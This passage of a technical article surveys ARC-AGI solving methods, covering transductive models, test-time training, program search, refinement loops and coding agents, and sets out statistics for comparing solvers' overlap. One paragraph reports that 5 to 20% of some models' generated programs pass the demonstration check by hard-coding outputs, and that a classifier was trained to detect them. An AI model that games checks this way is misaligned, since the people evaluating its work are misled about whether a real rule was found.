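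Franzen and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for multiplying. They take the geometric mean of the predictions from m versions and divide by a constant Z so that the probabilities again add up to 1. They measure error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a predicted distribution is from the true one. Then:

error of the combination = average error of the m versions + log Z

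A geometric mean is never larger than the ordinary average, so Z is at most 1 and log Z is zero or negative. The combination is therefore at least as good as a randomly chosen version, and it gains more when the versions disagree. The theorem does not guarantee that the combination beats the best single version or ranks the right grid first.

The same paper reports the score after each addition, for a model with 8 billion weights:

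| Stage | Score on the public evaluation set |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model, two samples | 18.3% |
| + test-time training | 44.5% |
| + one candidate from each of 16 versions | 62.5% |
| + choosing by the product | 67.6% |
| + searching for all candidates above 9% | 71.6% |

By the end, the solver had the correct grid among its candidates on 76.0% of tasks and submitted it on 71.6%, so it chose correctly on about 94% of the tasks where the correct grid was a candidate. Lowering the threshold from 9% to 0.5% raised the first figure to 83.5%, but the score rose only to 71.8%. The solver found the right grid on about 30 more tasks but got credit for only about one of them. On the others, the model assigned the right grid too low a probability for it to be chosen.

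Agreement across versions corrects for accidents of how the solver writes the task down, but not always for a false-positive rule. Rotating every grid in the made-up task by 180 degrees changes the corner rule to "fill the grid with the colour of the bottom-right cell", which still fits all the demonstrations. A model that merely tended to copy the first token would do worse on the rotated version, but a model that had learned the corner rule would not. Recolouring can be more effective than rotation. In the border task that Moghe and Chin analysed, the wrong rule depended on subtracting the digits that stand for colours. New colours would change those differences, so the rule would usually stop fitting the demonstrations.

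Augmentation also puts human knowledge into the solver, because a person decided that rotating or recolouring an ARC task leaves it essentially the same. mvakde uses augmentation but objects to it for this reason.

### Practice on invented tasks

The public training sets are small for training a language model, so most teams add synthetic tasks. Li and colleagues started from programs they had written by hand for 100 to 160 training tasks. Each program contained the task's rule and a generator of suitable input grids. A language model varied and recombined the task descriptions, then wrote new programs to match. Running these programs produced the grids. Their largest collection, which also drew on other sources, had 400,000 tasks. The transductive solver is trained only on the grids, so it learns to reproduce the programs' outputs without access to their code.

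Ivan Sorokin and Jean-Francois Puget of the chip company NVIDIA, competing as NVARC, took this approach further in their winning entry of 2025. According to NVIDIA, long reasoning in text and software tools would not fit within the competition's time limit, so the team did that work beforehand. Large models broke puzzles down into concepts and built new puzzles in stages, and a small model then trained on the results. NVARC published its code with 103,000 synthetic puzzles and 3.2 million augmented ones. At test time, a language model with 4 billion weights applied an improved version of the ARChitects' 2024 method. The entry also included a small recursive network of the kind described below.

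NVARC's 24.03% on ARC-AGI-2 was well ahead of second place, but the team had changed several things at once, so the score doesn't show how much the synthetic puzzles contributed. Other teams got less from theirs. Akyürek and colleagues had GPT-4 models write 6,426 task generators, but their solver did better after test-time training when they left out the generated tasks. The ARChitects found only one in every 50 to 100 of their generated tasks new and interesting enough to keep, and the 150 they collected did not help enough to justify continuing. Generating tasks in bulk is easier than finding ones worth keeping. *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system with more than 2.3 million tasks, generated from symmetries, paths through grids and cellular automata (grids whose cells change step by step according to their neighbours).

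Synthetic tasks can also make the evaluation easier than intended. Franzen and colleagues worried that other ARC-like datasets might happen to contain the same kinds of problem as the evaluation set, so they trained only on RE-ARC, which generates new examples of the 400 public training tasks. Training on the same synthetic collection could also lead two solvers to succeed on the same tasks, as could having published tasks in their training data.

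### Small networks without language training

In June 2025, Guan Wang and colleagues at Sapient, a company in Singapore, published a solver that isn't a language model. Their Hierarchical Reasoning Model has 27 million weights and was never trained on text. They reported that it scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation set, and they credited the result to a brain-inspired design in which a slow planning module and a fast working module take turns.

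Unlike a language model, the network also gets no demonstration pairs as input, only one input grid and a label for the task. Before it can answer, it has to train on the evaluation tasks' demonstration pairs to learn which transformation each label stands for. This is a form of test-time training, but it covers all the tasks at once.

ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (August 2025) tested the network on hidden tasks, where it scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. The organisers then changed parts of the system to find out which ones produced the score:

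- **The two modules.** They replaced them with an ordinary transformer, the standard design behind language models, of the same size. It came within about five points without any tuning.
- **The outer loop.** The system feeds each predicted grid back into the network for another attempt. Going from one pass to two added 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled the score. Most of the benefit came during training. A network trained with up to 16 passes did over 15 points better even when it made only one pass at test time.
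- **Other tasks.** The original system also trained on 560 tasks from outside the evaluation set. Without them, the score fell from 41% to 31%.
- **Augmentation.** The original used 1,000 variants per task, but 300 did nearly as well and 30 came within about four points of the maximum.

ARC Prize concluded that most of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model's performance comes from learning the particular evaluation tasks, and that the network learns little from one task that helps it with another. The first conclusion is well supported, but the second goes too far, because the network in that experiment still trained on all 400 evaluation tasks together and could have used what it learned from some to solve others. ARC Prize guessed that training on each task alone would give about 21%, close to the score of CompressARC, a much smaller network that works on one task at a time. mvakde later trained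 a different network on each task alone, and its score fell from 44% to 20%. If the Hierarchical Reasoning Model behaves similarly, about half of its score depends on what it learns from other tasks.

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau simplified the design into the Tiny Recursive Model, a single network that keeps a current answer and a set of working numbers. It updates the working numbers several times, uses them to revise the answer, and repeats this process up to 16 times. The model scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and about 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

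The usual count of 7 million weights for the Tiny Recursive Model leaves out its task labels. Each label is a list of numbers that the network also learns, and mvakde puts the labels at over 100 million weights in total. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports that accuracy falls to zero if the network gets a blank or wrong label. The same analysis found that a vote among 1,000 samples added 10.75 points to first-guess accuracy, so the recursion doesn't explain the whole score. Although the network is small, *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) reports that training it took more than 48 hours on four high-end graphics processors, far more computation than the competition allowed.

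mvakde's own network, published in March 2026, is a transformer with no recursion. It reached 44% on the ARC-AGI-1 public evaluation set and 7% on ARC-AGI-2 after an hour and a half of training on one consumer graphics card, at a cost of 67 cents. This is strong evidence that recursion isn't necessary for scores at this level. Removing the task labels lowered the ARC-AGI-1 score to 24%, the same drop as from removing the three-dimensional positions.

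The labels may also explain an apparent conflict with Akyürek and colleagues, who got worse results when tasks shared an adapter. Their tasks had no labels and looked alike to the model, so training on one could interfere with another. They had also already trained their language model on many ARC-like tasks, so it had less to gain from the evaluation tasks.

mvakde also pooled several runs and found that at least one of them had solved 55% of the tasks. That is 11 points above the main result, so even one method can solve noticeably different tasks from run to run.

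### An answer with nothing to check

Li and colleagues point out that a transductive solver always gives an answer, but nobody can check it against the demonstrations. This is because the predicted grid applies only to the test input. A solver that writes programs can run each one on the demonstration inputs and discard it if any output is wrong. If every program fails, the solver can report that it found no solution.

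Holding out one demonstration pair and asking the model to predict its output is a fairer test than asking for demonstration outputs already in its prompt or training data, which it could copy. A correct prediction can show that the solver handles that kind of task, but it doesn't show that the model treats the test input in the same way.

Probability is the usual substitute, and how well it works depends on the puzzle. Franzen and colleagues also trained a model on Sudoku, where the rules are the same every time. It solved 53% of 1,000 new puzzles, and whenever the correct grid was among its candidates, it chose that grid. They attribute its accuracy in choosing to how easy a finished Sudoku is to check. In ARC, a model can infer the wrong rule and assign a high probability to a wrong grid. For the made-up task, such a model could give a grid of 8s in all 16 versions.

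## Solvers that find a rule first and check it on the examples

Induction solvers look for a rule, usually a short Python program, that can be run on the demonstration inputs as well as the test input. A language model writes many candidate programs, and the software around it runs each one on the demonstration inputs and discards those that don't reproduce the known outputs. Induction depends on this check, which isn't possible for a predicted grid because the grid applies only to the test input.

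The search program that won the 2020 competition worked the same way, but it mechanically tried combinations of ready-made grid operations. A language model trained on a lot of code wastes fewer attempts, because it tends to propose programs that a person might write after looking at the grids. It can also go beyond any fixed set of operations, which is why Li and colleagues chose unrestricted Python, although they also wrote a library of helper functions for jobs such as extracting objects and detecting symmetry.

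### The algorithm

In its simplest form, the method fits in a few lines:

```
survivors = empty list
repeat B times:
    sample a program f from the model, given the task
    if f(input) = output for every demonstration pair:
        add f to survivors
for each f in survivors:
    add one vote for the grid f(test input)
submit the two grids with the most votes
```

B is the search budget. A program that crashes or runs for too long counts as a failure. If no program passes, the solver can leave the task unanswered, vote among the programs that came closest, or predict a grid directly.

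For the made-up task about the most common colour, the model might write these two programs, which follow the intended rule and the corner rule:

```
def most_common(grid):
    cells = [cell for row in grid for cell in row]
    colour = max(set(cells), key=cells.count)
    return [[colour for cell in row] for row in grid]

def corner(grid):
    colour = grid[0][0]
    return [[colour for cell in row] for row in grid]
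```

Here is what happens to them and to two other candidates:

| Fill the grid with | Demonstration 1 | Demonstration 2 | Demonstration 3 | Survives? | Test output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the most common colour | 4s, right | 6s, right | 2s, right | Yes | 3s |
| the colour of the top-left cell | 4s, right | 6s, right | 2s, right | Yes | 8s |
| the most common colour in the top row | 4s, right | 6s, right | 2s, right | Yes | 3s |
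| the colour of the centre cell | 4s, right | 6s, right | 5s, wrong | No | (3s) |

The check removes only the last program, which would have given the correct test output. It can't separate the intended rule from the corner rule because both pass.

The solver then chooses by vote among the answers from rules that fit the examples. Suppose that out of 100 samples, 60 fail, 25 use the corner rule, 10 use the most common colour and 5 use the top row. The corner rule gives the grid of 8s 25 votes, and the other two rules give the grid of 3s 15. The solver submits both grids and gets credit for its second choice. The vote depends on how often the model writes each rule, which may not match how natural the rule seems to a person. Drawing more samples only measures these frequencies more precisely. In the border task that Moghe and Chin analysed, all five attempts led to the same wrong rule, so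 voting could not have helped.

A program can even pass without containing a rule, by storing the demonstration outputs and returning the matching one when it recognises an input. In *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code*, an account of three months of experiments for the 2025 competition, Trelis estimated that 5 to 20% of its models' programs had hard-coded outputs. A simple text filter missed many of them because the stored values were scattered through the code, so the team trained a small classifier to find them. The team gave these programs less weight in the vote instead of removing them, because they occasionally led to a correct answer.

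The number of wrong rules the check can exclude depends on the demonstration pairs. To address this, Nguyen and Trinh (2026) generated synthetic tasks in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*. They accepted a task only if up to eight similar rules, and every rule one small edit away from the correct one, each failed on at least two of its six pairs. Twelve shortcut methods, such as copying a demonstration output, also had to fail. Nguyen and Trinh acknowledge that this excludes only the alternatives they tested. Real ARC tasks have no such guarantee. Even so, programs that fit the demonstration pairs are usually right. In the tests by Li and colleagues, about 9% of them gave the wrong test output.

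### How many programs it takes

Greenblatt's system, with its roughly 8,000 programs per task, made this approach popular in 2024. It also showed the model some of its failed programs and asked it to repair them. The number of samples matters because a correct program can be rare among a model's attempts. If each attempt is correct with probability p, the chance that at least one of B attempts is correct is 1 − (1 − p)ᴮ:

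| Correct programs | B = 64 | B = 1,000 | B = 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 47% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.6% | 10% | 55% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.06% | 1% | 8% |

Each tenfold increase in the budget lets the model solve tasks that are about ten times harder for it. If a set contains similar numbers of tasks at each level of difficulty, each increase raises the score by about the same number of points. Trelis describes this pattern, with performance rising roughly with the logarithm of the number of samples until it levels off. Chollet and colleagues estimate that Greenblatt's approach would need about 100 million programs per task to reach 85%, which implies a gain of roughly ten points for every tenfold increase.

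Improving this way takes a lot of compute. Training the model can raise p for many tasks at once. Li and colleagues trained theirs with the same objective as a transductive model, but replaced the output grid with the text of a known correct program, f. Training minimises the average of −log P(f | D, x), where D is the demonstration pairs and x is the test input. The quality of the synthetic practice tasks mattered a great deal. With 2,048 samples per task, the model solved 11.07% of the public evaluation tasks when GPT-4o-mini had written the descriptions of the practice tasks, and 18.78% when the stronger GPT-4 had written them.

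### Learning from failed programs

Most sampled programs are wrong. SOAR, the system Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer (2025) present in *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis*, uses them as training data instead of discarding them. It alternates between two phases. In the first, a language model writes programs for a task and revises the promising ones. In the second, the same model trains on what the search produced, so that it writes and revises better programs in the next round.

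The training data include failed programs because every program that runs is a correct solution to *some* task. The centre-cell program above fails on the third demonstration because it produces 5s instead of 2s. SOAR can use hindsight relabelling, which keeps the three input grids and replaces the outputs with the ones the program produced. This creates a new task, "fill the grid with the colour of the centre cell", which the program solves.

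SOAR first learns on training tasks. It then samples programs for the evaluation tasks, checks them on the demonstration pairs and trains on the results, without seeing the test outputs. Pourcel and colleagues report that it solved 52% of ARC-AGI-1's public test set. (*ARC Prize 2025* describes this figure as an improvement of "up to 52%", which is a different thing.)

Trelis argues that some of SOAR's apparent gains from training at test time come from sampling. With 32 samples per task, the largest model's score rose from 26% to about 41% after one round of this training. But the system had drawn 6,000 programs per task to get the training data, half of them revisions. A fair comparison would give the untrained model a similar number of samples, and the difference is then much smaller. According to Trelis, the training mostly makes the model write rare correct programs more often. That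 is useful if the model will face similar tasks later, but a solver that has already found a correct program for the current task can use it without the training.

Test-time training suits transduction better than induction because a transductive solver can immediately train on the demonstration outputs. An inductive solver needs programs to train on, so it has to solve part of the problem first.

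### Revising a rule after seeing where it fails

In 2025, many of the best systems used more of their computation to revise candidates. *ARC Prize 2025* calls this a refinement loop, in which the solver generates candidates, tests them, and uses the results as feedback for the next attempt. For the centre-cell program, the feedback might be that the output for demonstration 3 was all 5s but should have been all 2s. The model can then look for a property that the third grid shares with the other two.

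Jeremy Berman, in *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5*, describes an early version, which he built after reading about Greenblatt's result. He later replaced Python with English. As Berman, in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, explains, the new system had a limit of 40 written instructions per task:

1. The reasoning model Grok 4 writes 30 candidate instructions.
2. If none of them is perfect on the demonstrations, the system takes the best five and asks for a revision of each.
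3. If there is still no perfect candidate, it puts the five highest-scoring instructions into one prompt and asks for five new ones that draw on all of them.

Forty attempts is far fewer than Greenblatt's 8,000, although each one takes far more computation because the model reasons before it writes. Some rules, such as those about irregular shapes, are easier to state in English. But no interpreter can run English, so a language model has to carry out the instructions. If the output is wrong, the rule may be wrong, or the model may have misapplied a correct rule. Trelis tried the same approach with a small open model, and it worked on easy ARC-AGI-1 tasks but not on ARC-AGI-2.

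Eric Pang kept Python and had his system build a library of useful program parts as it ran. Trelis puts both his score and Berman's in the high 20s on ARC-AGI-2's public evaluation tasks. Since the two systems used the same model and scored about the same, the choice between Python and English seems to have mattered less than the model.

Moghe and Chin instead had the harness treat finding the pattern and writing the program as separate stages. They used DeepSeek V3.2, an open model, with its extended reasoning switched off. This separation makes errors easier to trace, because if the description is correct but the program fails, the mistake is probably in the code.

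A refinement loop can't detect a false-positive rule. The corner program gets all three demonstrations right, so there is no error to correct. Berman's procedure revises only when no candidate gets every demonstration right, so on the made-up task it could find the corner rule in the first step and never look for another.

The gains can still be large. When ARC Prize tested a refinement harness from the company Poetiq on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 31% to 54%, while the cost per task rose about 38-fold, from $0.81 to $31. It is unclear how much of the gain came from the feedback, since a system that spends 38 times as much can also make many more independent attempts. Trelis ran its own experiments with the same number of attempts with and without revision, and on ARC-AGI-2, revision never did better than sampling more programs. However, the team's models were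 much weaker than Gemini 3 Pro, and Pourcel told them that only the larger models had benefited from revision on ARC-AGI-1.

### Why Trelis scored 1.67%

Trelis set out to extend SOAR to ARC-AGI-2, and its best Python-writing entry scored 1.67% on the semi-private set, or two tasks out of 120. The entry used SOAR's 14-billion-weight model, compressed to run about twice as fast, and made 64 attempts and 32 revisions per task. With so few tries, a solver will usually miss any task for which fewer than one program in 100 is correct.

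More samples would probably not have been enough. The team spent thousands of dollars running larger commercial models to collect correct programs for training, but found programs that were right on both the demonstrations and the test for only 8 of the 120 public evaluation tasks. They did better on the training set, but still solved only 50 of its 137 hardest tasks. Their small model therefore had almost no examples of the kind of program it needed to write, and training on its own successes could not help on tasks where it had none.

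The team also wondered whether Python was the wrong language for some tasks. Lewis Hemens, one of the two researchers, wrote a program for an evaluation task by hand and found it much harder than solving the puzzle by clicking on cells. But the team acknowledged that Pang scored nearly 30% with Python, so it seems more likely that the models were too weak. Pang and Berman used a model that reasoned at length, whereas SOAR's models wrote code without reasoning first.

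The team also had a practical problem, because nobody can tell in advance whether a generated program will loop forever or use up the computer's memory. Time limits stopped the loops, but the team never fully solved the memory problem, and its software sometimes crashed during submissions. The team eventually switched to the Tiny Recursive Model, a transductive network, and scored 6.67%.

### Reasoning models

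Before it answers, a reasoning model may propose a rule in its text, test it on a demonstration, find a mismatch and propose another. *ARC Prize 2025* quotes an example in which QwQ 32B writes that "maybe each input row is being duplicated three times in the output", followed by a question about how this fits with the rest of the grid. This resembles induction, except that the model then writes the output grid directly, cell by cell, as a transductive solver does.

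The check is also weaker than in the algorithm above, where a Python interpreter applies a program the same way every time and the harness compares every cell. A reasoning model applies its rule in text and can make a mistake, skip a demonstration or decide too early that the rule fits. It can also state one rule and write a grid that follows another.

*ARC Prize 2025* suggests interpreting a chain of thought, the text that a reasoning model writes before its answer, as a program in natural language. This is a loose use of "program", because a Python program can be run on a new grid, while a chain of thought records one attempt on one grid and may contain no general rule. The length of the text is also a poor guide to the task. On one ARC-AGI-1 task, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens, and the more expensive Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000. A model could state a simple rule in 96 tokens,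 but it could hardly check it cell by cell on several grids.

Users usually can't see everything a commercial system does. ARC Prize lists several techniques that such systems appear to combine, including writing programs in natural language, backtracking, using feedback from a second model, and voting among many parallel chains of thought. When ARC Prize tested the preview version of o3, it had to set the number of samples separately from the amount of reasoning. A single answer from a "model" can therefore come from a search much like the ones above.

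The length of a model's reasoning also limits how much it can search. Nguyen and Trinh cite ARC Prize's measurements of Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, which scored 22.8% on ARC-AGI-2's semi-private set at low reasoning effort and 42.4% at very high effort. Under the competition's limits on time and hardware, the model could write about 62,000 tokens per test input, enough for one long attempt but not two.

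Nguyen and Trinh therefore got the second attempt with less computation. After the model had reasoned and written its grid, they asked it to write a Python program and ran the program on the demonstrations. If the program reproduced the demonstration outputs, its output for the test input could serve as the second answer, and these answers were usually right. Together with other changes, such as starting every task's long first attempt before any second attempt, this raised the score from 26.81% to 44.03% within the time limit. They had also trained the model on 1,036 of its own successful chains of thought, but they attribute most of the gain to how they ran the model.

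GPT-6.2 scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 in ARC Prize's standard test, which provides no tool for running code, so a model can score near the top without one. Such a tool can still make a large difference for weaker models.

### Coding agents

A coding agent is a language model that can write files, run programs, read the results and decide what to do next. In the refinement loops of 2025, a person had usually fixed the sequence of steps in advance, whereas an agent can choose its own tests. On the made-up task, for example, it could count the colours in each grid before writing a rule.

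Symbolica's *SotA ARC-AGI-2 Results with REPL Agents* (2026) describes an agent of this kind written in 350 lines of Python. With Claude Opus 4.6, it scored 85.28% on ARC-AGI-2's public evaluation set. Symbolica reports that the agent raised GPT-5.2's score by about 10 points and Claude Opus 4.5's by about 20. The company made these measurements itself, on published tasks. The gains are therefore more informative than the absolute score, because familiarity with the tasks would help a model with or without the agent.

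Frieder built a system for the offline competition, where the hidden tasks rule out this problem but hardware is scarce. For each task, several independent agents write and test programs in separate workspaces. A refiner stage then inspects their solutions and revises the candidate outputs. This system reached 87.22% on the public leaderboard.

Separate workspaces keep one agent's early mistake from spreading to the others, so agreement between them is better evidence that they are right. But all the agents run on the same language model, so they can still tend toward the same wrong rule. The refiner also makes the system harder to classify, because it revises output grids as well as reading programs, and a submitted grid may not exactly match any program's output.

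Much of the engineering went into fitting a large model onto small machines. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the open model that Frieder used, has well over 100 billion weights, many of them divided into small subnetworks called experts, only a few of which process any given token. Frieder removed some of the experts, stored the remaining weights at three bits each, and trained the compressed model to imitate the original. A small additional model, trained on records of the agents' work, predicted upcoming tokens to speed up generation. Memory and speed determine how many agents can work at once and for how long, and therefore how much searching they can do. For one of the final submissions, Frieder also trained the weights with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts.

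Frieder's view is that no single component accounts for the result, and a comparison with Nguyen and Trinh supports this for the language model. Nguyen and Trinh ran the same model on the same kind of hardware for the same twelve hours, gave it a tool for checking programs, and scored 56.67% on the same hidden tasks. The 30-point gap must come from what the two teams did with the model, but they compressed, trained and ran it differently, so the comparison can't show how much the independent agents or the refiner contributed.

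Yi-Chia Chen's system won the 2026 competition with 91.25%, but Faisal's article does not describe how it worked or whether it wrote programs. Faisal reports that all the winning solutions are open source.

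## How overlap between two solvers is measured

Two solvers with the same score may have solved quite different tasks, so comparing them requires task-by-task results. The tasks a solver answers correctly are its solved set, or coverage. Most measures of overlap compare the number of tasks in both solved sets with the sizes of the two sets.

*Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* (Bober-Irizar and Banerjee, 2024) made an early comparison of this kind. Its solvers are now obsolete, but the numbers are small enough to check by hand and illustrate most of the ways overlap can mislead.

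One solver was DreamCoder, an existing program-search system adapted to ARC. It writes programs in a small language of grid operations, and a neural network estimates which operations a task needs so the search tries likelier programs first. The other was GPT-4, a language model from 2023, which wrote the output grid directly. It had three attempts at each task: on the original grids, with rows and columns swapped, and with the grids rotated.

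On the 400 public training tasks of ARC-AGI-1, DreamCoder solved 70 and GPT-4 solved 85. The study reports an overlap of 37%, which means that GPT-4 also solved 26 of DreamCoder's 70 tasks. The other counts follow by subtraction:

| | GPT-4 solved | GPT-4 failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamCoder solved | 26 | 44 | 70 |
| DreamCoder failed | 59 | 271 | 330 |
| Total | 85 | 315 | 400 |

### Six numbers from one table

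| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Union: tasks that at least one of them solved | 26 + 44 + 59 | 129 |
| Gain from adding DreamCoder to GPT-4 | 129 − 85 | 44 |
| Gain from adding GPT-4 to DreamCoder | 129 − 70 | 59 |
| Overlap coefficient: shared tasks divided by the weaker solver's total | 26 / 70 | 37% |
| Jaccard index: shared tasks divided by the union | 26 / 129 | 0.20 |
| Cohen's kappa: agreement beyond chance | see below | 0.18 |

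The union is the score the pair would get if the right answer were chosen whenever either solver found it. Adding solvers, or more runs of the same solver, can raise the union but never lower it, so a large union or a large gain is weak evidence that the solvers have different abilities.

The overlap coefficient ignores how much stronger one solver is than the other. A solver that got all 400 tasks right would overlap 100% with DreamCoder, however it worked. But its Jaccard index with DreamCoder would be only 0.18 (70/400), about the same as GPT-4's. A low Jaccard index can mean either that two solvers are good at different things or that one is much better.

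Kappa is the only one of these measures that uses the 271 tasks that both solvers failed. It comes from research on how far two human raters agree. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, applied it to right and wrong answers in order to compare image-recognition networks with people, and called the result error consistency:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

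Observed agreement is the share of tasks that both solvers got right or both got wrong. DreamCoder and GPT-4 both solved 26 of the 400 tasks and both failed 271, so their observed agreement is (26 + 271)/400, or 0.743. Expected agreement is the share that independent solvers with the same accuracies would reach. DreamCoder solved 17.5% of the tasks and GPT-4 solved 21.25%, so this is 0.175 × 0.2125 + 0.825 × 0.7875, or 0.687. Kappa is (0.743 − 0.687)/(1 − 0.687), or 0.18. A value of 1 means the solvers succeeded on exactly the same tasks, 0 means they agreed as often as independent solvers would, and a negative value means they agreed less often.

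*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) gives a more intuitive reading of kappa. If two solvers are equally accurate, and one copies the other's results on a random fraction of the tasks and answers the rest independently, kappa equals the fraction copied. When the accuracies differ, kappa is harder to interpret because it can no longer reach 1. For example, if GPT-4 had solved all 70 tasks DreamCoder solved and 15 others, kappa would have been only 0.88.

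### Complementary, but more alike than chance

Bober-Irizar and Banerjee consider 37% a low overlap. They suggest that an ensemble, a system that combines several solvers, could almost double performance if it chose well between these two. The union of 129 is 84% more than DreamCoder's total, but only 52% more than GPT-4's.

Whether 37% is low depends on how much overlap chance would produce. Two independent solvers with these scores would share about 15 tasks (70 × 85/400), an overlap of 21%. The real pair shared 26, and independent solvers would share that many less than once in a thousand times. The solvers were complementary in practice, since each solved many tasks the other didn't, but they still agreed more than independent solvers would.

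How much more is uncertain, because the usual large-sample formula gives a 95% interval for kappa of roughly 0.07 to 0.29. Klein and colleagues found intervals of similar width in simulations with 400 trials and recommend at least 1,000, but an ARC-AGI-2 evaluation set has 120 tasks. They also recommend calculating the interval by bootstrapping, repeatedly drawing tasks at random with replacement and recalculating kappa to see how much it varies.

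The low overlap may also be limited to the easier tasks. On the 400 public evaluation tasks, DreamCoder solved 18, GPT-4 solved 32, and a voting system that combined them solved 35. The vote put DreamCoder's answers first, so it could lose a correct GPT-4 answer only on the five tasks where DreamCoder had proposed a wrong one. Together, the two solvers therefore solved between 35 and 40 tasks, so GPT-4 solved 10 to 15 of DreamCoder's 18, or 56% to 83%, where chance predicts 8%. The numbers are small, but they don't support the idea that the two solvers had separate specialities on harder tasks.

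### Icecuber, larger models and ensembles

The study also included Icecuber, the hand-built search program that won the 2020 competition. It solved 209 of the 400 training tasks, including 66 of the 70 that DreamCoder solved. That is an overlap of 94%, compared with 52% expected by chance. Kappa was 0.29, close to the maximum of 0.32 possible given the gap in accuracy between the two solvers.

DreamCoder and Icecuber search in different ways but build their solutions from similar parts, which explains the 94%. According to the published version of *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning*, most of the 81 operations in DreamCoder's language are at least loosely based on Icecuber's. Both programs did well on tasks about objects, gravity and symmetry, but neither could handle tasks that require copying something from one example to another or filling in a complex pattern. The language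 models did best when the output closely resembled the input and the grids were small, but they didn't always solve or always fail any obvious category of task. These patterns come from an informal look at the tasks, so they can suggest differences between the solvers but not measure them.

The larger language models mostly solved the tasks that the smaller ones solved, plus others. Four sizes of Meta's LLaMA model, from 7 to 65 billion weights, solved 13, 15, 24 and 37 training tasks.

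In the ensembles, each solver voted for its candidate grids, and the three grids with the most votes became the answers. A DreamCoder grid counted for 20 votes, each GPT-4 grid for 3, and Icecuber's three grids for 8, 4 and 4. DreamCoder and GPT-4 together solved 129 training tasks, which included every task that either had solved alone. Adding them to Icecuber raised its training score from 209 to 228, but on the evaluation tasks the three together solved 161 and Icecuber alone solved 160. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee point out that Icecuber's author had designed its operations from hand-made solutions to 100 of the harder tasks, which may have left the others little to add. They chose the voting weights after looking at the results, so the ensemble scores are probably a little too high.

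### Some tasks are easier for everyone

The calculation of 15 shared tasks assumes that every task is equally likely to be solved, and ARC tasks vary enormously in difficulty. Suppose that each of two unrelated solvers has a probability of 0.8 of solving any task in one half of a set and 0.1 in the other half. On 400 tasks, one would expect:

| | Tasks | Each solver solves | Both solve |
|---|---|---|---|
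| Easier half | 200 | 160 | 128 |
| Harder half | 200 | 20 | 2 |
| All | 400 | 180 | 130 |

The two solvers share 130 of the 180 tasks that each one solves, or 72%, while the simple chance calculation predicts 45%. The extra agreement comes entirely from mixing easy and hard tasks. Within each half, the solvers share exactly as many tasks as independence predicts, which is 128 in the easy half (0.8 × 0.8 × 200) and 2 in the hard half (0.1 × 0.1 × 200).

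Kappa doesn't fix this. It comes to 0.49 for the whole set and 0 for each half. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of vision models, explains why by rewriting the formula:

κ = 2 × covariance / (1 − expected agreement)

The covariance is positive whenever two solvers tend to succeed on the same items, whatever the reason. A simulated baseline has the same limitation if it ignores item difficulty. *HumanVQA* (2026), which compares models with people on questions about images, estimates chance overlap from 100 simulated responders that have a model's exact accuracy but make their errors on random items. Real errors cluster on hard items, so two responders can overlap more than this baseline even when they have nothing else in common.

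Shared difficulty could thus account for all of the above-chance agreement between DreamCoder and GPT-4, and could also produce the nested sets of puzzles that the LLaMA models solved.

### Two solvers near the top must overlap

If two solvers each get 95% of tasks right and never miss the same one, they still have 90% of the tasks right in common. Their overlap coefficient is then 90/95, or about 95%, which is the lowest it can be. Since it must fall between about 95% and 100%, it contains almost no information.

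Kappa can still vary at this level, but it depends on very few tasks. On a 120-task set, each solver misses six:

| Misses in common | Kappa |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.05 |
| 1 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 1 |

A single task moves kappa by about 0.18, as much as the whole kappa between DreamCoder and GPT-4. Kappa is undefined if both solvers are perfect, because its denominator is zero, and it is always 0 if exactly one is perfect. Klein and colleagues advise comparing systems at around 75% accuracy and no higher than 90%. The best commercial models have passed that limit on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, so a useful comparison of them would need harder tasks or older results.

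Very weak solvers cause the mirror-image problem for kappa. Of the 297 tasks on which DreamCoder and GPT-4 agreed, 271 were shared failures.

### Comparing a solver with itself

The most useful addition to any overlap figure is the overlap between two runs of the same solver. In the example with an easier and a harder half, a rerun would share 72% of its solved tasks with the first run. If another solver also shares 72% with the first run, it overlaps with that run as much as the rerun does, so the overlap gives no reason to think the two solvers differ.

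Now suppose the second solver has the opposite strengths, with a 0.1 probability of solving each task in the first half and 0.8 in the second. Each solver still solves 180 tasks, or 45%, but they have only 32 in common, an overlap of 18%. An overlap so far below 72% would be good evidence that the solvers really differ.

Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks vision models by their resemblance to the brain, makes a similar adjustment by dividing a model's error consistency with people by people's error consistency with one another. For ARC, Li and colleagues compared the overlap between different kinds of solver with the overlap between retrained copies of the same kind (see the next section).

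Reruns matter because an ARC solver's results can vary a lot between runs. Pooling mvakde's runs, for example, gave a score 11 points higher than the main result. In *Structural Grid Descriptors Predict Within-Task Solver Success on ARC-AGI*, Pendharkar (2026) ran two search programs under 28 settings each, 44,800 runs in all, and got enough mixed results to compare successful and failed runs on the same task. That variation comes partly from the settings and partly from luck.

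A recent ARC-AGI-2 system shows what is missing when there are no reruns. Land (2026), in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, describes a solver that generates up to 29 candidate grids for each test input. Eight come from models that read the task as text, ten from models that see it as an image, and eleven from models that write code. Land reports "substantial complementarity" between the three groups. On the 130 test inputs for which the system generated all 29 candidates, the published counts imply that at least one text candidate was right on 84, at least one image candidate on 88, and at least one code candidate on 95:

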